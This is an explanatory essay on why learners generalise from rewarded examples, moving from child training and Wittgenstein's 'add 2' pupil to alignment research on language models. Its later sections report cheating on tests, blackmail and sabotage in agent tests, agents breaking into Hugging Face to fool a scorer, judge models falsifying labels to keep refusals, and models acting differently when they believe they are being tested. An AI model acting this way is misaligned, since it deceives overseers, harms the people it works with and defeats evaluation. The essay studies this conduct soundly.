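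In one example, a trainer at an institution for children with intellectual disabilities rewarded the children for greeting people with a wave. They learned to wave to that trainer but usually not to anyone else. With only one trainer, "wave to this person" and "wave to people" earn exactly the same rewards. After a second trainer joined in, the children began greeting more than 20 other staff members who had never rewarded them.

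Stokes and Baer recommended using several different examples, varying the details of the training, and including things the pupil will also meet outside it. They also suggested making it hard for the pupil to tell when a reward will come, and choosing behaviour that ordinary life will go on rewarding, such as greeting people, who will often return the greeting. To vary the right details, the trainer still has to guess which ones the pupil might otherwise rely on.

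### Practice that builds understanding

Bethany Rittle-Johnson, Robert Siegler and Martha Alibali argued in *Developing Conceptual Understanding and Procedural Skill in Mathematics* (2001) that pupils don't have to understand a procedure before they practise it, although Benny's case and Brownell and Moser's experiment could suggest that they do. They gave fifth- and sixth-graders practice at placing decimals on a number line and tested their skill and their understanding, for example of how large a decimal is. Children who understood more at the start gained more skill from the practice, and those who gained more skill went on to improve more in understanding.

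They concluded that the two develop together, each helping the other. In *Not a One-Way Street* (2015), a review of studies in several areas of mathematics, Rittle-Johnson, Michael Schneider and Jon Star also found evidence of influence in both directions. They thought it too early to say that teaching concepts first is always best.

This is a good reply to the claim that practice produces only empty routines, but it doesn't justify Benny's kind of practice. A child who places 0.3 + 0.4 at 0.07 on a number line can see that something is wrong, because 0.07 lies well to the left of 0.3. Benny's answer key would only have shown him that the accepted answer was 0.7. Practice probably builds understanding when the task lets the learner see how the parts relate, as the two boys' heights did for Benny.

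### Continuing "add 2"

No amount of marking can single out one rule with certainty. Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point with an imaginary pupil in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). The pupil has learned to write number series on request, and a teacher has checked the work on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks the pupil to continue "add 2" past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil replies that they are continuing the series in the same way as before.

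The pupil seems to have understood the instruction as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on". Every answer the teacher approved fits that rule as well as the intended one. The same holds for any finite number of approvals. If a teacher has approved the first N terms of 2, 4, 6 and so on, then for any number c, the formula

g(n) = 2n + c × (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − N)

gives exactly the same N terms, because one of the brackets is zero each time. After three approvals with c = 1, the series continues 2, 4, 6, 14. Each further approval rules out some formulas but leaves infinitely many.

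Giving the pupil a reason doesn't remove the problem, because the pupil has to understand the reason too. If the teacher explains that each number must be 2 more than the last, the pupil may think "2 more" means something different after 1000. Wittgenstein used the example to ask what it means to follow a rule at all, and philosophers still disagree about his answer. The example also applies to ordinary teaching, since a teacher who checks just past 1000 will catch this pupil but miss one who goes wrong after 10,000.

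Real pupils rarely do this because most people who have learned to count find it natural to continue the series as the teacher does. Wittgenstein compared his pupil to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip to the wrist. Teachers rely on pupils sharing their natural reactions whenever they judge from a few right answers that a pupil has understood. The Brelands shared no such reactions with their pigs, which had deposited coins correctly for weeks before they started rooting at them.

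## The same conduct for different reasons

Wittgenstein's pupil gives the answers the teacher wants until the series passes 1000. Similarly, an agent may act correctly in every case anyone has checked, but for a reason that will lead it to do something else in a later case. That reason corresponds to the pupil's rule, and nobody can identify it from the agent's conduct.

### Kant's shopkeeper

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. Kant thought this was no reason to believe that the shopkeeper acts on a principle of honesty, because fair prices are also good for business. Similarly, a cashier may give correct change because the manager counts the till.

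Kant held that only acts done from duty have moral worth. He also had the more practical worry that other motives produce right acts only when circumstances happen to favour them. Suppose a shopkeeper could overcharge a child by 1 coin. The parents find out one time in ten, and then take away business worth 50 coins. Overcharging therefore gains 1 coin and loses 5 on average, so a shopkeeper who cares only about profit will charge the fair price. But overcharging a traveller who will never come back costs him nothing, so he will do it, while an honest shopkeeper would still charge the fair price.

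As with the two cashiers, a reward based on what local customers pay can't favour one motive over the other. Including travellers in the training helps only if the shopkeeper doesn't know that somebody is watching how they are treated. A shopkeeper who knows this has a selfish reason to be honest with travellers too. A developer can only reward conduct that a person or a program observes. Training can still include cases in which the agent believes nobody is checking, but only while the agent can't tell observed cases from unobserved ones.

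Language models may not have motives in the way a shopkeeper does. For most of the experiments below, we only need to ask what the model's conduct depends on. If an experimenter changes only the chance of getting caught and the conduct changes too, then the conduct depended on that chance, whatever was going on inside the model.

### Honest programs that taught cheating

An experiment with programming problems suggests that training a model only on honest results can still make it cheat more. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, problems along with tests for its programs, and one test in each problem was wrong. For example, one problem asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but one test gave 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which the experimenters counted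 as cheating.

The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. It cheated 28% of the time. They then sampled ten attempts at each problem and kept only the honest ones. They used another model to find the cheating and checked the results by hand. This left 146 solutions, each with the model's written reasoning. They then deleted the instruction to cheat from the questions and fine-tuned the model on what remained.

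On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before this training. A copy that learned from honest solutions with the instruction still in place cheated less often.

The written reasoning probably explains much of the difference. It mentioned the tests in half of the solutions, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered working around the wrong test and then wrote a correct program. Training on such examples with the instruction deleted teaches a model to think about getting past the tests when nobody has asked it to, and apparently the model then sometimes acts on that thought.

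The experimenters wrote that training on honest solutions produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on dishonest ones. Readers raised several objections online. One said the comparison was unfair because the ordinary training kept the instruction to cheat in the questions. A model trained that way may learn to cheat when told to, and the test questions didn't always include that instruction.

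Others wanted to see what happened when a model learned from the programs without the reasoning, and the experimenters agreed that this would be very informative. Without that test, we can't rule out that the programs themselves carried some trace of the instruction. A model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through text that seems unrelated to it, and the experimenters thought this might partly explain the effect. To check, they trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. GPT-4o also began to cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a great deal from the start, cheated less, but still more than copies trained with the instruction left in. So the effect can't depend entirely on a model learning from its own text. The honest results also seem to have the stronger influence on a model that already cheats often.

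Another objection is that training may make a line of reasoning more common without strengthening the motive that the reasoning describes. An update makes the written text more likely by whatever change to the network is easiest, and that change may not strengthen the computation that originally produced the text.

The experiment also used imitation instead of reward, and it deleted an instruction after generating the examples and before training on them, which is unusual. The experimenters say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. But an outcome reward gives the same credit to every token in a successful attempt, including any thoughts about cheating that the agent didn't act on. If some other part of training makes such thoughts common, rewarding the honest programs that follow them could also reinforce the thoughts.

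### Cheating with permission

The reason for bad conduct can also affect what a model learns from it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models which learned to cheat for reward on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. The misbehavior spread far less when the training prompts said cheating was allowed.

The rewarded act was the same in both cases, but it fits a different kind of character in each. Someone who cheats is dishonest and may well be dishonest elsewhere, while someone who does the same thing with permission is only doing what the task allows. If training strengthens whichever character best fits the rewarded text, giving permission changes which character it strengthens. Researchers call this method *inoculation prompting*.

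In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether this and two other remedies remove the wider misconduct or only hide it. They fine-tuned models on narrow kinds of bad conduct, such as writing insecure programs without telling the user. Earlier work had found that such training can make a model praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, even though none of the training examples did anything like that.

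Diluting the bad examples with good ones seemed to work well. When insecure programs made up 20% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when Dubiński and colleagues told it to answer in a template that looked like code, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate was at most about 2% on ordinary questions and 31.2% with the template. Training on insecure programs and then on up to 10,000 good conversations also left some misconduct that the template could bring out.

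In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. It prevented misconduct on ordinary questions, but the sentence giving permission became a trigger for it. Harmless sentences of a similar form could also trigger it, even when they meant the opposite. These sentences triggered less misconduct when the model learned from its own text or when the examples included written reasoning, but neither condition removed the misconduct completely. Both conditions are usually present in reward training, so inoculation may work better there than in most of these tests.

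These were small, artificial experiments in imitation. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies can be useful, because they also reduced misconduct when the cues were present. But a model that passes the standard tests may have learned to behave well in general, or only when nothing in the prompt resembles the bad examples. Testers can't tell which unless their tests happen to include the right cue.

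### One set of examples, two values

If the same examples fit several motives, a developer could try telling the model which motive they are meant to show. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model learns to predict the text of documents that discuss a *model spec*, a description of how the model should behave and why.

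Li and colleagues first tried this with fine-tuning examples that expressed preferences for some cheeses over others, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things or American things, or for no deeper reason. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a fondness for America. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same examples.

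The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies given only the documents showed these values less strongly, so the cheese examples contributed too.

This is the cleanest evidence in this area that examples of conduct don't determine what a learner learns from them. The copies had identical fine-tuning, so only the earlier documents can explain the difference between them. It is less clear that the copies learned reasons. A document that explains a liking for cream cheese by affordability also more or less describes the model as liking affordable things, and the model may just be behaving as described.

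Li and colleagues then tried the method on more serious conduct. In their test, a model handling a company's email discovers that it may soon be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why it is risky to argue that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools, quite unlike the test.

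| Training | Harmful acts, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful acts, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The explanations in the documents also greatly reduced the data needed to teach good conduct. Without the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many conversations to do as well. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions came close to zero, so the test was too easy to show whether the documents still made a difference. With enough examples, the documents may not be needed.

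Li and colleagues also compared two longer versions of a five-rule spec, about equal in length. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other split each rule into many smaller ones. Both led to better conduct than the original five rules. The explanations were better than the smaller rules at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the original rules, 12% with the smaller rules, and 2% with the explanations.

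### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct similar misconduct in Claude. In the company's tests, Claude works as an agent with a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down, sabotaging a research project, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of runs across the three tests.

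The researchers first trained the model on cases very similar to the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of such cases and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts, keeping only those in which the AI resisted the temptation. Although every example showed the right conduct in nearly the same situation as the tests, the rate fell only to 15%.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as telling the model to weigh its uncertainty, act openly and leave the final decision to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The model still resisted the temptation every time, but its responses now discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

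This is nearly the same procedure as in the programming experiment. In both, the experimenters used an instruction to shape the reasoning, kept only examples of good conduct, and removed the instruction before training. The model became worse after training on thoughts about cheating and better after training on thoughts about ethics. The two results are fairly good evidence that a model learns from the reasoning in its examples as well as the conduct, although neither experiment changed the reasoning while keeping every other word the same.

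In the most efficient examples, which looked nothing like the tests, a *user* faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences do more without human approval, because attacks are coming too fast for the staff. Claude discusses why the current limit exists and suggests ways to speed up approval, but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

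| Fine-tuning examples | Size | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right conduct in cases like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on advice therefore worked as well as training on about 28 times as much data from cases like the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct in many other situations. This result matters more than needing less data, because a model can do well on a test just by learning what to do in similar situations.

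Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be an example of this. Anthropic trained it on cases like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The training depended on good advice. Claude drafted a response to each question, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a long document that describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrating the conduct, and that doing both works best.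 Brownell and Moser's pupils benefited in a similar way from learning why borrowing works. But the rewriting may have improved the advice in other ways, such as by making it clearer or more careful, so better reasons may not explain the whole effect.

Documents about the constitution also helped, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiments. Combined with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate series of tests. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in an unfamiliar situation, a model does what its pretraining text, often science fiction, suggests an AI would do. In one of the tests, the model misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

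### What reward contributed

These results don't show that reward is useless for teaching conduct. Anthropic already rewarded Claude for responding well to harmful requests, but nearly always in plain conversations. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied background instructions to some of these conversations. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. A model trained on this mixture improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests than one trained only on the plain conversations.

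The improvement was small but noticeable, though the training added no new explanation of why the conduct was right. A model trained on harmful requests only in plain conversations may learn to be careful only in that setting. Adding irrelevant tools to the training conversations breaks the link between the setting and the careful conduct, much as moving the coin broke a similar link in CoinRun.

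Reward training also preserved what the documents had taught. Kutasov and colleagues applied it to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had learned from documents about the constitution. Those three behaved better than the fourth throughout, and all four improved, so the two kinds of teaching seem to add to each other. The improvement also counts against the idea that Anthropic's reward training had caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think the training had failed to cover situations of that kind.

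### What the Claude experiments leave open

Most of the comparisons in *Teaching Claude Why* used imitation, because it was quicker to test. Kutasov and colleagues say they have also used the same prompts in reward training, with similar effects, but they give no figures. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

The reasons in these experiments are also *stated* reasons, given in the explanation a user would see, because Anthropic had turned off Claude's private reasoning for the examples. As with written steps in mathematics, a model can give a good reason that has no effect on what it does. The experiments show that putting ethical reasons into the training examples changed the model's later conduct, but not that the model now resists temptation because of the reasons it gives.

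After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did this. A model can evidently learn to describe a character without fully adopting it.

Anthropic also wrote the constitution, trained the models, designed the tests and reported the results, and it has a commercial interest in Claude seeming safe. It did publish several unflattering findings, including the failure of its first attempt. Li and colleagues' work also comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, but outsiders can repeat it because they used openly available models and released their code.

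### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder soon reported that they did it to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. An investigation published in August found that this was only part of the motive, and probably the smaller part.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

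Each task required an agent to obtain a secret code by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents soon worked out the codes by a forbidden route. They could have submitted them and stopped, because OpenAI's scoring apparently checked only the code. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a code obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive it and hoped to find information about how it worked in Hugging Face's systems.

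A language model classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Many wanted both. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30.

This difference matters for prevention. An agent that only wants an answer has no reason to continue once it has one. Many of these agents already had an answer but wanted to appear to have reached it legitimately. They expected someone to check their steps, so they tried to falsify the record of them. This is an extreme form of the problem with process rewards, in which a learner tries to satisfy the grader.

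The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it thought this would be manipulative. But such doubts seldom changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

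Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to run experiments that could only help the others. A desire for a high score on their own task can't explain this. Wijk and colleagues mention that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations, which may be part of the reason, but didn't investigate this.

The investigators' evidence about motives has clear limits. They had no time to check the classification of the 100 agents in detail, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They inferred motives from written reasoning, which may be incomplete. They also didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so their findings can't show that outcome rewards caused it.

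### Judges that change the label

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested about 14 models from six developers in simulated situations. One of their experiments is especially useful for studying motives because it changes only the consequences of an act.

A model had to judge whether an AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused in every transcript, either because the work would help a government watch its citizens or because it involved trying to cause distress in other AI models. The truthful label was therefore "non-compliant". In one version, the judge learned that developers would train future models not to behave like the AI in transcripts labelled "non-compliant". In the reversed version, developers would train them not to behave like the AI in transcripts labelled "compliant".

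A judge that labels only for accuracy should give the same label in both versions. Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label 85.6% of the time when the truth would discourage refusals, and 16.7% of the time when it would not. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. In their written reasoning, some judges acknowledged that the AI had refused, then stated that their aim was to avoid training such refusals away.

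Part of the problem was a loose definition, since a judge could argue that an AI that refuses to do harm is complying with some higher instruction. A stricter definition reduced Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model now declined to give a label. When the researchers kept the loose definition but explicitly allowed models to decline, Claude models usually did, but some gave the false label in up to 26.7% of cases.

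Models from other developers gave far fewer false labels, with GPT-5.5 at 11.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1.1%. But the researchers chose transcripts about topics Claude models tend to care about. Other models might distort their labels on different topics.

The result complicates the case for teaching reasons. Many people would sympathise with the judges' motive, and a model that refuses to help with mass surveillance in a new situation is doing what its developer hoped. But the same values led the judges to give false answers when they could have declined. Values that carry over to new situations will also affect answers in some where the developer wanted only accuracy. Rewarding a model for refusing harmful requests would never have revealed this.

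In another simulation, managers overruled an AI agent that had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 runs but always told the team. The two models seem to have shared an objection, so similar reasons can also lead to different conduct. A model needs to learn both when to object and what it may do about an objection.

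Even a single model can act differently across runs of the same simulation. In one simulation, a company founder was concealing a payment to himself, and GPT-5.5 altered the records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it recognised the fraud and refused to help, or warned the investors without telling him. We can therefore learn little from one run about what a model's conduct generally depends on.

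Lynch and colleagues looked for failures and refined the situations until they found some, so their rates don't estimate how often models behave this way in ordinary use. None of the incidents was real, and some of the models may have realised this. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, but it hid its interference at about the same rate in the runs where it didn't mention this.

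### When the model thinks nobody is checking

A model that can recognise a test can behave differently during one, just as a shopkeeper who can tell locals from travellers can treat them differently. In its original 2025 blackmail study, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. This was only a correlation, since whatever made a situation seem real could separately have made blackmail more likely.

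Lynch and colleagues describe a later experiment in which researchers at Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents the thought of being tested. The model's blackmail rate in the original test rose from 0% to about 7%.

Suppressing activity inside a network can have side effects, so the 7% may not match what the model would do in a real office. But the result suggests that the 0% score depended partly on the model recognising the test. In the other 93% of runs the model still didn't blackmail anyone, so most of its good conduct in this test seems to have had another basis.
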